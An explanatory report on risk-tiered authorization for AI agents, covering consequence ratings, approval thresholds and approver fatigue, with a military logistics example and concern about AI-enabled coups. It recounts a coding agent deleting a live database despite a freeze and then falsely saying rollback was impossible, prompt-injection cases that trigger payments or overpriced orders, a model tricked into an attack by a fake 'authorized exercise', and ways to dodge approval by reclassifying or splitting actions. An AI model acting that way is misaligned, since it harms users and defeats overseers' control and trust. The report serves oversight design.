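# Risk-tiered authorization: matching the strictness of approval to the consequences of an AI action

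## What risk-tiered authorization is and why it is proposed

Risk-tiered authorization is a method for deciding which actions an AI system may take alone and which need a person's consent first. It applies to AI agents, which are systems that act as well as write, by placing orders, changing files, sending messages or steering machines. An organisation that uses the method sorts its agent's possible actions into tiers by consequence, meaning how much harm an action could do, how far it reaches and how hard it is to undo. All actions in a tier need the same kind of authorization. A threshold is the amount of money, expected harm or another measure above which an action falls into a stricter tier.

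Lenient tiers use standing grants, which are permissions someone gives in advance for a bounded class of actions, without approving each one. Strict tiers require live approval, which is a person's decision on one specific action before the agent carries it out. The strictest tiers require multi-party approval, which is live approval by two or more people. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, makes the same distinction between live approval and standing grants. At one level the agent needs explicit approval for each consequential action, and at the next it carries out a defined class of such actions under a mandate and escalates cases at the limits of that mandate.

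Working systems already use risk-tiered authorization. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, an agent can freely read logs and edit files in the user's own project, but it must ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle tier, in which the agent acts and the user gets a notice and has perhaps thirty seconds to cancel.

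### One action, from proposal to log

Suppose an army puts an AI agent in charge of a brigade's supplies. The agent can reorder spare parts, reroute a convoy, cut a unit's communications and release a weapon from the armed drone that escorts the convoy. A staff officer drafting the tiers for this invented system might begin like this:

| Action | Consequence | Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder spare parts | Small; a clerk can cancel the order | Standing grant, up to a spending limit |
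| Reroute a convoy | Hours and fuel; some danger to the crews | Standing grant for cleared roads, with notice to a duty officer who can cancel |
| Cut a unit's communications | Isolates several hundred people, but a technician can restore the link | Live approval by one officer |
| Release a weapon | Deaths that nobody can undo | Multi-party approval |

The draft looks sensible, though the third row turns out to be a mistake.

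Suppose the enemy captures one of a battalion's radios and starts listening, and the agent proposes to cut the battalion off the network. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) places the safety question at this point, while the action is still only a proposal: under what conditions does an AI-generated action acquire the authority to change anything outside the AI? In UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build*, the agent first prepares an exact "intent", which records the operation, its targets, its timing and the conditions that must hold. Here the intent would name the battalion, the network, the start time and the captured radio. An order to "secure the network" would be too vague, because the agent would then be choosing its targets while already acting on them.

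Software outside the agent assigns the tier. In the sequence that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes, rules first block some actions outright, then other rules approve low-risk actions, and whatever remains goes to a person. An action that nobody foresaw is therefore reviewed by a person rather than approved by default. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains why this software is kept separate from the agent. Training and instructions make a model less likely to propose forbidden actions, but they do not always work, and an attacker can keep trying.

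Cutting off the captured radio needs live approval, so the action waits for an officer, who can approve, reject or change it. If the officer does not answer, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organisation choose whether to end the action or hold it. Burak Oktenli, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, says high-stakes military actions should wait for a limited time and then abort. Aborting is plainly right for a strike, but less obviously right for the captured radio, since the enemy can keep listening while it stays connected.

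Approval covers only this intent. In the UT Austin design, it expires after fifteen minutes, can be used only once, and lapses if any detail of the intent changes. The software checks the conditions again just before execution. If a patrol has recovered the radio in the meantime, the software stops, and the agent has to prepare a new intent. Otherwise the cut goes ahead and the system logs it. *ANASSA* (2026), an architecture for agents that work with spatial data, says the human part of such a log should record who approved and in what role, when, what they decided or altered, what evidence they looked at, and which version of the plan they authorized. An order for brake pads would go through the same steps without waiting for approval, because a standing grant already covers it.

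### Approving everything and approving nothing

Tiers are more complicated than either of the obvious alternatives, so the case for them has to begin with why those fail.

An army that required approval for every action would struggle to supervise a fast AI agent. Oktenli's essay for the Modern War Institute imagines a battlefield agent that chains together hundreds of small decisions a minute. At three hundred a minute, a single officer would have a fifth of a second for each. Adding officers would rebuild the staff that the agent was supposed to relieve, and people who face an endless queue of requests start to approve them without reading. Oktenli's own objection is that slowing autonomous systems to human speed gives the advantage in tempo to an adversary that doesn't slow its own.

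Surapani and colleagues criticise two ways of letting an agent work without approving each action. An organisation can give the agent an account with broad permissions before work begins, but nobody yet knows which actions will follow. Or it can let the agent act and read the logs afterwards, which helps an audit but comes too late to prevent permanent effects.

An accident in July 2025 shows the problem at a small scale. An agent on the coding platform Replit was building software for the company SaaStr under repeated instructions to freeze all changes. According to the UT Austin slides, on the ninth day it ran a destructive command against the live database and erased records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. It then falsely reported that a rollback was impossible, but a restore worked. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent's credentials still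 gave it access to the live data. A log would have recorded the deletion without preventing it, and some actions, such as a weapon release, can't be undone afterward.

Surapani and colleagues suggest applying more scrutiny to riskier actions. Low-risk reading needs only a narrow credential and a log. Medium-risk operations must pass an automatic check at the server. Payments, deletions, permission changes, external messages and software deployments need approval from the person whose authority the agent is using.

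### The argument about power

A second argument for tiers starts from the worry that some of the orders an agent receives may be unlawful, whereas everything so far would hold even if all of them were lawful. This worry is why the scheme interests people who study concentration of power as well as software engineers.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that can fully replace those people removes this dependence, because a developer or a government could make it loyal to a single person. A leader would then need nobody's cooperation to seize power. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives a recent example of soldiers refusing. Several South Korean commanders disobeyed orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, which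 probably prevented something worse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise writes in the document that sets out how Claude should behave that illegitimate power grabs have needed "many hands" and that AI could make those hands unnecessary.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give three reasons why someone might build a military AI that obeys one person. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to demand obedience. Designers will struggle to specify what a system should do when the law and the commander disagree, or when two authorities disagree about the law. A war, or the threat of one, could lead militaries to deploy systems before anyone settles the matter. The danger here is an AI that does exactly what its commander wants, so making AI systems reliably obedient does not help.

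The argument applies only to AI systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when the report came out, and deployed widely enough to replace soldiers. Human refusal has also never been a dependable check. The same report counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all of them with human soldiers. Still, refusal sometimes works, and full automation would remove that check.

The logistics agent shows how little automation this might take. Suppose a general plans to dissolve the legislature and expects one battalion near the capital to defend it. He orders the agent to cut that battalion's communications. The draft tiers require only one officer's approval for this, because a technician can restore a radio link in minutes, and that officer works for the general. But a few hours of silence could decide whether the coup succeeds, and coups have succeeded with a handful of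 battalions when their leaders could keep other forces from intervening. The action should require multi-party approval, with at least one approver outside the general's command.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose something close to this, though they stress that they are unsure which rules would work best. They sketch two arrangements for autonomous weapons. In one, each officer commands only a small group of systems, so a general needs human subordinates to move a large force. In the other, a large force can act as a unit, but several people must approve its orders. Larger changes of objective would need more approvers, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders. At AI companies, several people might have to consent before anyone uses a model without safeguards, and research projects that use more computing power could need more signatures. The later Forethought post lists multi-party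 authorization among possible rules for autonomous weapons, along with geofencing and a cap on how much autonomous force one person may command.

Multi-party approval restores only part of the human check that automation removes. A battalion has hundreds of people who might refuse to shoot, and they see their targets in person, while three approvers see them on a screen. Approval protects most against AI that is openly loyal to a leader. The Forethought report also warns of AI with a secret loyalty and of a small group with sole access to the strongest systems. A secretly loyal agent could give its approvers false evidence, and a group that builds its own drones in private would not go through the approval process.

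Another response is to have the AI itself refuse. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal to build agents that decline unlawful instructions, as opposed to "AI henchmen" that serve their principals regardless of the law. It supports the aim but doubts that such agents can be engineered, because nobody can reduce the behaviour of a deep-learning system to fixed rules. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power even when the request comes from Anthropic. Such training is useful, but clever users can get around it. Oktenli's essay describes a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group persuaded a model that it was running an authorized exercise and used it against roughly thirty organisations. An approval gate outside the model would not have relied on the model to judge whether the exercise was authorized.

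### Why an institution might accept checks on a few actions

A general staff might agree to approve a few actions even if it would never agree to approve every one. As an invented example, if the logistics agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one officer spends three minutes on each, the brigade needs 500 hours of approval a day, or more than sixty officers on eight-hour shifts. If only twenty of those actions need live approval, and two officers each spend three minutes on every one, approval takes two hours of officers' time a day. This time saving depends on irreversible actions being a small share of the total.

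How much a safeguard slows work also affects whether it lasts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that overcautious rules are harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove, because the leader can point to the lost productivity. A rule that barely slows work gives him no such excuse, although it protects little if he can redraw the tiers himself. Forethought's post on government deployment argues that protecting a democracy is worth little if the democracy then loses to a foreign rival, so the post favours safeguards that barely slow adoption. Oktenli goes further and argues that a commander who cannot limit what an autonomous system does will not dare to use it at the front.

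Risk-tiered authorization adds little work because nearly all lower-risk actions need no approval, so anyone who wants to avoid approval will try to get an action treated as one of these. Reclassification means getting an action treated under a less strict tier than its consequences warrant, for instance by describing the battalion's isolation as network maintenance. Splitting means dividing one large action into several that each fall below a threshold. The usual answer to splitting is a rolling total, in which the system adds up actions over a moving period and checks the sum against a limit. A sequence of steps that each look harmless can also be dangerous without anyone intending it. *AI-GRACE* therefore recommends that the organisation's authorization cover the order of actions and their combined exposure as well as each action alone.

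### Three failures that a check may catch

How well each of these checks works depends on what it is meant to stop, and cutting the battalion's communications can go wrong in three ways.

The agent may simply be mistaken. For example, an officer might tell it to isolate the unit with the captured radio, and it picks the wrong battalion because two call signs look alike. Everyone involved wants the same result, so anyone who knows the facts, including the officer who gave the order, can catch the error.

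The agent may instead act beyond its instructions. Its task is to keep supply messages moving, and it finds that silencing a battalion frees bandwidth. Every fact in its request can be accurate, so the approver has to compare the action with the original instructions, which the person who gave them is well placed to do. The Replit deletion was a failure of this kind. Outsiders can also cause such failures. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is asked by a user to summarise invoices, reads a message containing planted instructions, and triggers a payment with valid credentials.

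A person may also give an illegitimate order. If the agent identifies the right battalion and does exactly what the general told it to do, checking the action against the facts and the instruction will reveal no problem, so the approver has to judge the order itself. Anthropic suggests asking whether the process is widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or other institutions can hold the person to account, and whether the action is open or relies on concealment. A general who hides the cut from his own defence ministry does badly on all three.

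The catch rate of a check is the share of wrong or illegitimate actions it stops, and its miss rate is the share it lets through. The same check can have very different catch rates for different kinds of failure. If the general alone approves his own orders, he may stop most of the agent's mistakes and excesses, but the catch rate for his own illegitimate orders is zero. Adding a second approver whose next promotion depends on the general may not raise that rate much.

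## How to rate the consequence of an action

The staff officer's draft put the communications cut in the wrong tier because the officer considered only reversibility, and only its technical side. A fuller rating of consequence also covers the severity of the harm, the number of people affected, the action's effects outside the organisation and its effect on later oversight. The organisation then needs a rule that turns these ratings into a tier, and two reasonable rules can give different tiers for the same action.

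### The dimensions of consequence

Severity is how bad the outcome is for each person or thing the action affects. The rating should describe what happens if the action is wrong, because approval exists for that case. An order to reroute a convoy harms nobody if the convoy reaches its depot, but it could send the crews into an ambush. Some fields have a unit for severity, such as money in payments or expected civilian deaths in strike approval. Most actions have no such unit, so the rater has to pick a word from a scale.

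The number of people an action affects is easy to overlook in software, because an agent can use the same command on one record or a whole table. The rating therefore has to consider the command's targets as well as its name. In an exercise from the UT Austin slides, an agent is ready to publish grades for 120 students. A mistake could harm one student if it affects a single grade, or all 120 if it is repeated throughout the file.

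Effects outside the organisation deserve a separate rating because the organisation has less power to repair them. In the UT Austin scheme, an agent may save a draft where colleagues can see it and only has to give notice, but a person must approve the exact text of an email. The email may matter no more than the draft, but once it is sent, the organisation cannot make the recipient forget it. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, similarly groups external communications with financial transactions and data deletion as operations that need stricter approval. For an army, the outsiders include civilians, allies and an adversary who may respond to a mistake before anyone can explain it.

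An action that weakens later oversight can score close to zero on every other measure of consequence, because the harm lies in later actions that the oversight would have exposed or deterred. Suppose the logistics agent turns off the log of weapon releases at midnight. Nobody is hurt, no money moves, and an administrator can turn the log back on in the morning. But investigators can't reconstruct what the drones did that night, and anyone who knew about the gap could have exploited it.

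The same reasoning applies to a court's access to military systems. If a court stops half of a commander's illegitimate orders, cutting its access means it will stop none of the later ones. A rival chain of command, such as a police force that answers to a different minister, is a different kind of check, because its members can refuse to join a coup and can resist one. An agent that isolates them removes people who might have stopped everything the commander does next.

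A workable rule is to put disabling a check in at least the same tier as the most consequential action the check covers. Disabling the log of weapon releases, the court's access or the rival force's communications then goes in the top tier, while disabling an office printer's log stays near the bottom. Administrators archive logs and replace keys every day, and requiring several signatures each time would bring back the endless queue, so the rule can exempt maintenance that leaves overseers able to see and stop as much as before. It should not exempt every routine task. UT Austin's strictest tier includes replacing a root key, a system's master credential, which hurts nobody but can decide who controls the system afterwards.

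The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires government departments that license proprietary software for automated decisions to keep the government's right to examine the software for an audit, an investigation or a court case.

### What it takes to undo an action

Technical undo means that a procedure can restore the earlier state. In the Replit case, the agent wrongly said that no such procedure existed. An agent could as easily claim that one exists when it doesn't, so an action should be rated as reversible only if someone has tested the restore. Other actions have no true undo, only compensation, such as a refund for a wrong charge. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends that agents break large tasks into steps that each have a compensating action. This helps with bookkeeping, but a refund that arrives after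 the customer's rent was due does not undo the missed rent payment.

Time also matters, because an undo works only if it finishes before the harm becomes permanent:

time to notice + time to decide + time to undo < time until the harm is permanent

The time needed to reverse an action includes the time to notice the problem and decide to fix it. A technician may need only ten minutes to restore the battalion's link, but headquarters might take three hours to notice the fault because the battalion would have reported it over that link. The general's troops need only two hours to occupy the legislature. Deciding to restore the link can take even longer, since the technician works for the general. A rating therefore has to record who can order the reversal. If the only person who can order it is the one whose original order might be illegitimate, the action is irreversible for the purpose of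 checking that person.

Some actions can be undone, but only at an unrealistic cost. Turning a convoy around takes fuel and hours. The army can cancel an order for custom-made parts, but after the supplier has cut the metal, the cancellation fee may approach the full price. An action should be rated as permanent when undoing it would cost more than anyone would pay.

Some effects persist even after an action is formally reversed. A benefits office that wrongly stops a payment can reinstate it six months later with arrears, but the claimant may have lost their home by then. If a battalion loses its radio link and therefore fails to defend a legislature, restoring the link would not bring the legislature back. Deleting a published file does not delete the copies readers have already made.

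### Lowering a tier by changing the action

An organisation can often redesign an irreversible action so that it belongs in a lower tier. For example, instead of deleting old records, an agent could move them to a holding area for thirty days, after which a separate process erases them. Moving the records is reversible, so a standing grant may be enough. The final erasure is still irreversible and keeps its strict tier, although one approval could cover a month's records.

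A delay justifies a lower tier only if someone receives notice, has the power to cancel and is likely to find an error in time. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay. The thirty-second cancellation window in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suits a user who is watching the screen, but it would be little help with a mistake that accountants find only at the end of the month.

Staged execution limits how far an error spreads before someone finds it. An agent that has to update 5,000 radios could update fifty, wait for someone to test the results, and then continue. Staging doesn't help if the agent starts the second batch before anyone has tested the first. The tier should also reflect the whole plan of 5,000 radios, because rating each batch separately would let an agent get a lower tier by splitting a large action into small ones.

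Technical limits can also reduce the consequences of an action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes nested restrictions on an agent's files, network access, request rate and budget, which cap the damage from any one action. Its example is Codex CLI, a coding tool that can run in "full-auto" mode because an isolated environment contains its mistakes.

For the captured radio, the agent could revoke only that radio's key and leave the rest of the battalion connected. This meets the security need and affects one device, so a single officer could reasonably approve it. If the whole battalion has to be disconnected, the cutoff could expire after ten minutes unless an approver outside the general's command renews it. A weapon release is harder to redesign, because a delay gives people time to cancel the order but the strike itself cannot be reversed.

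### Three ways to combine the ratings

To compare the methods, give each dimension a score from 0 for no effect to 3 for an extreme one. These are invented scores for the logistics agent:

| Action | Severity | Irreversibility | People | Outside effects | Oversight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder spare parts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reroute a convoy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Cut a battalion's communications | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
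| Release a weapon | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

The officer's draft has four kinds of authorization. Rating by the sum of the scores divides the 15 possible points into quarters, with the lowest quarter requiring a plain standing grant and the highest requiring multi-party approval. Rating by the highest single score assigns a standing grant to 0, a standing grant with notice to 1, live approval by one officer to 2, and multi-party approval to 3. Rating by a fixed list uses the draft as the list.

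| Action | Sum of scores | Highest single score | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder spare parts | Standing grant | Standing grant with notice | Standing grant |
| Reroute a convoy | Standing grant with notice | Live approval by one officer | Standing grant with notice |
| Cut a battalion's communications | Live approval by one officer | Multi-party approval | Live approval by one officer |
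| Release a weapon | Live approval by one officer | Multi-party approval | Multi-party approval |

Adding the scores gives the worst result here. One officer could release a weapon, because the strike kills only a few people and leaves oversight intact, and those low scores offset the severity of the deaths. The communications cut is also one point away from needing no live approval. Heavier weights for severity and oversight would help, but someone would have to justify them. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post, points out that simple linear scores can beat intuition when people validate them against real outcomes. A bank can do that with thousands of past loans, but an army has no comparable record of illegitimate orders to an AI agent.

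US government computing has long used the highest single score to rate systems. In *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, the US standards institute NIST separately rates the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. In its guidance on *selecting security control baselines*, NIST calls the highest of the three ratings the "high water mark" and uses it to choose a system's protections. In a worked table in Clayton State University's *FIPS 199*, a system rated low for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and high for availability counts as high overall.

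This rule assigns the logistics agent's communications cut to the right tier, because low scores on other dimensions can't offset a 3 for oversight. But it also requires officers to give too much attention to small matters. The duty officer would get a notice for every order of brake pads, since the supplier is outside the army, and an officer would have to approve every new convoy route. Raising the threshold for a score of 1 would prevent some of this. The rule also doesn't add up scores, so an action that scores 2 on all five dimensions gets the same tier as one that scores 2 on a single dimension.

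With a fixed list, nobody has to score anything while an agent waits. UT Austin's list has five tiers:

- reading and inspection
- reversible work in the agent's own copy
- reversible changes that others can see
- external actions such as emails and published grades
- irreversible or destructive actions, which need two people or an emergency procedure

A list is predictable, and a commander cannot lower a named action's rating by arguing over one point at a time. But a list depends on its writers' foresight, and the staff officer's list got the communications cut wrong. An action's name also leaves out the circumstances. Cutting off a battalion's communications during an exercise differs from doing so near the capital during a constitutional crisis. AWS therefore recommends combining fixed properties of the operation and its target with signals at the time of the request, such as its frequency,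 the hour and recent anomalies.

The best approach is probably to combine these methods. A list can name the actions that always need several approvers, including those that disable oversight. For actions not on the list, the highest single score can determine the tier. The sum of the scores is still useful for deciding which of two requests in the same queue an officer should read first. A model that labels actions automatically would need the same rules.

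### Canada's impact levels

Canada's directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people and organisations. It assigns each system as a whole, rather than each decision, to one of four levels before the system goes into use. The table gives the levels and approvals in the 2023 text, and then the approvals in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the next amendment.

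| Level | Impact | Reversibility and duration | Approval, 2023 text | Approval, 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Deputy head | Deputy head |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | Treasury Board | Treasury Board |

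A deputy head is the senior official in charge of a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials among the improvements, which fits the draft's new approvals at the two lower levels.

These approvals allow the system to operate, but a separate rule covers individual decisions. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The boundary between Levels II and III is therefore much like the boundary between a standing grant and live approval.

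The directive describes its levels by reversibility and duration, but departments determine a system's level by adding up scores. The questionnaire in the May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about impact, which include reversibility and duration, account for 52 of those points, and questions about data account for 55. A score of up to 25% means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

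A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which puts it in Level II, where the decision does not require a person to make it. Such a system is unlikely, since one with grave effects on people usually handles sensitive data as well, but the example shows how much adding up points can reduce the weight given to irreversibility. Safeguards can lower the score further, because a department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. That would take a system from 55%, in Level III, to about 47%, in Level II.

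Under the tool's instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that has never studied whether a harm is reversible may therefore get a lower score than one that knows the harm is permanent. For AI actions, choosing the highest-scoring option in such cases is safer, and it gives nobody a reason to stay ignorant or submit a manipulated estimate.

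### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Many organisations rate hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with frequency on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell carries a label such as low, medium or high, which approximates risk, defined as frequency multiplied by severity. Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these grids can produce decisions worse than random ones.

His simplest case has two categories on each axis. Hazards that are low on both count as low risk, hazards that are high on both count as high risk, and the rest count as medium. Frequency equals a constant minus severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and "high" means above 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.65 then has frequency 0.10 and a risk of 0.065, and the matrix labels it medium. A hazard with severity 0.40 has frequency 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, more than twice as much, but the matrix labels it low.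 Every medium hazard in this example has a risk below 0.125, and every low hazard has a risk of at least 0.125. Ranking a medium hazard against a low one by label is therefore always wrong, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time.

A matrix can misrank hazards even when frequency and severity are unrelated, as Eight to Late explains in another post, but a negative relationship between them makes it worse than chance. That relationship is common because organisations work hardest to make their most severe hazards rare. Cox also estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because it gives very different risks the same label.

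*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) is the main empirical reply, and it tested the problem on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. The researchers took frequencies from Canadian data for 1987 to 1996 and assigned severities by judgment. Frequency and severity had a strong negative rank correlation (−0.81), but the matrix still put the observed hazards in the right order. Epstein-Barr virus, labelled medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while the hazards labelled low ranged from 0.003 to 3. Cox's reversal appeared only when the researchers generated hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, were labelled medium, although a real virus with a fitted risk of 10 was labelled low.

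Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that the practical scope of the problem was limited and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. None of the infections they observed fell into the high or very high categories, where authorization matters most, so the study could not test how well a matrix separates grave hazards from moderate ones. These categories were probably empty because blood services had already reduced the worst risks. The thousandfold range within the low category supports Cox's complaint that labels can hide large differences.

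Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices from a practitioner's point of view. He accepts that users who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can get misleading ratings, but he values matrices for presenting data and getting timely results in a workshop. This is a fair defence of using a matrix to aid discussion, but it is weaker when software uses the rating to decide whether anyone reviews an action at all.

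A tier scheme can avoid Cox's reversal by leaving frequency out of the rating. Nobody can estimate how often a general will try to silence a loyal battalion, and a low guess would offset the severity of a coup. Rating by consequence alone misses small harms that an agent repeats thousands of times, so a rolling total has to catch those. Raters can also still disagree. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a warning in the international standard on risk assessment that ratings vary significantly between the people who fill in a matrix, and two officers scoring the communications cut could differ by enough to change its tier.

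## Where to set the thresholds

Ratings rank an agent's actions, from brake pads to weapon releases, but they don't show where in that ranking live approval should begin. That depends on what a check costs, how much harm it prevents, and how often actions are wrong. The error rate is best left out of the rating, but it matters for the threshold because approvers with no errors to catch cost money and prevent no harm.

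### The basic rule

Take one action that an agent proposes, and let

- p be the chance that the action is wrong or illegitimate
- L be the loss if a wrong action goes ahead
- d be the catch rate of the check
- c be the cost of the check, including the cost of the delay
- r be the share of sound actions that approvers wrongly refuse
- V be the value of a sound action

Without a check, the expected loss is p·L. A check stops a share d of the wrong actions, so on average it saves p·d·L. The organisation pays c every time. It also loses V whenever approvers refuse a sound action, which happens with probability (1 − p)·r. A check therefore pays when

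p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·r·V

Dividing both sides by p·d gives the threshold, which is the loss above which approval is worth having:

L > [c + (1 − p)·r·V] / (p·d)

Suppose one parts order in 1,000 is wrong, each check costs $20, and the approver catches half of the wrong orders and never refuses a correct one. Checking 2,000 orders then costs $40,000 and stops one wrong order on average. The checks are worth the money only if a wrong order would lose more than $40,000, so orders with less at stake can go through on a standing grant.

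A catch rate of one half may be generous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 13.6% for paid testers who reviewed a coding agent's commands, and at that rate the threshold rises to about $147,000. The other inputs matter as much:

| Change from the starting values | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | $40,000 |
| Approvers catch 13.6% of wrong actions | $147,000 |
| One action in 100 is wrong | $4,000 |
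| One action in 10,000 is wrong | $400,000 |
| Delay raises the cost of a check to $200 | $400,000 |
| Approvers refuse 6% of sound actions, each worth $1,000 | $160,000 |

The 6% in the last row comes from an experiment in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and let 94.1% of the required actions through. Their catch rate is much better than 13.6%, but more than a third of the actions they reviewed were wrong, far more than one in 1,000. A refusal also loses less than V if the agent can ask again. For an order of brake pads, the loss may be an hour's delay.

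The catch rate depends partly on how much time the organisation gives each check. In *Counting the Bandages*, a 2026 paper on measuring the time that AI saves, an AI reviewer looked for defects in AI-written drafts. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours lost. It caught 32% of defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so they save time compared with no check when more than 4.5% of drafts are defective. One lookup saves time when more than about 1.6% are defective. These results cover one model on one task, but they suggest giving moderately risky actions a quick check and using the thorough check only above a higher risk threshold.

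The threshold for requiring a second approver follows from the same reasoning. If a second approver costs another $20 and catches half of the wrong actions the first one misses, the pair stops 75% of wrong actions instead of 50%. The second approver is then worth the cost when a wrong action would lose more than $80,000. A second approver adds less when both rely on the same false report, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

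### Errors that repeat

L should include the losses from later errors with the same cause. The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A vendor plants an instruction on its catalogue page to treat a rival as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The overcharge on the largest permitted order is about 8,300 rupees, which might not justify a check. Overcharges on forty such orders would total about 333,000 rupees, and a check on the first order could have prevented them all.

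In the book's simple model of this, the expected harm from an unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that go unreviewed. Suppose that harm starts at 80% of the cost of a review. If errors didn't spread, reviewing nothing would minimize total cost. With the book's illustrative rate of spread, reviewing about 92% of actions does. The model leaves out missed errors and wrong refusals, and according to the book, nobody has estimated its parameters. Still, it gives a reason to set the threshold lower for an agent that repeats its decisions many times before anyone looks at the results.

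### How a lower threshold can weaken protection

So far we have treated d as constant, but approvers who get more requests may read each one less carefully. A threshold that makes sense for each action separately can then be wrong for all of them together.

Suppose a headquarters handles 100 actions a day that would each lose $1 million if wrong, and 900 that would each lose $50,000. In each group, one action in 1,000 is wrong, and a check costs $20. If checks catch 50% of errors, the threshold is $40,000, so checking the smaller actions seems worthwhile. The last column shows what happens if reviewing ten times as many requests cuts the catch rate to 20%.

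| Per day | Check the large actions only | Check all, 50% caught | Check all, 20% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented on large actions | $50,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss prevented on small actions | $0 | $22,500 | $9,000 |
| Cost of checks | $2,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Net benefit | $48,000 | $52,500 | $9,000 |

Protection against the worst actions falls by more than half. The lower threshold is already a mistake if the catch rate drops below about 47%.

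Some evidence suggests that attention falls this fast. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. Sending the reviewer all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%. This result follows directly from the fatigue Turan assumed, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in real people.

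The rarity of wrong actions could matter as well as the volume of requests. If almost all the added requests are sound, wrong actions become a smaller share of the queue. Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people can still see the target about as well as before but want more evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport screeners show similar patterns. Reading a request for approval is a different task from searching an image, so the effect may not be the same size.

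People can also turn the check off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had allowed every action without a prompt because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The catch rate is then zero for both large and small actions.

An organisation should therefore find out how many requests its approvers can read carefully in a day, and give them the requests where p·d·L is largest. If that leaves out actions that are still worth checking, it can hire more approvers or redesign the actions. Lowering the threshold without doing either spreads the same attention over more requests.

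### How many actions are irreversible?

The size of the queue depends on what agents do. The largest published count comes from Claude's developer, Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. A tool call is a single step, such as running a command, reading a record or sending a message. Claude classified each call using the instructions and conversation around it. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

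The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes labeled human involvement where the researchers found none. Actual involvement can also fall well short of live approval. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%).

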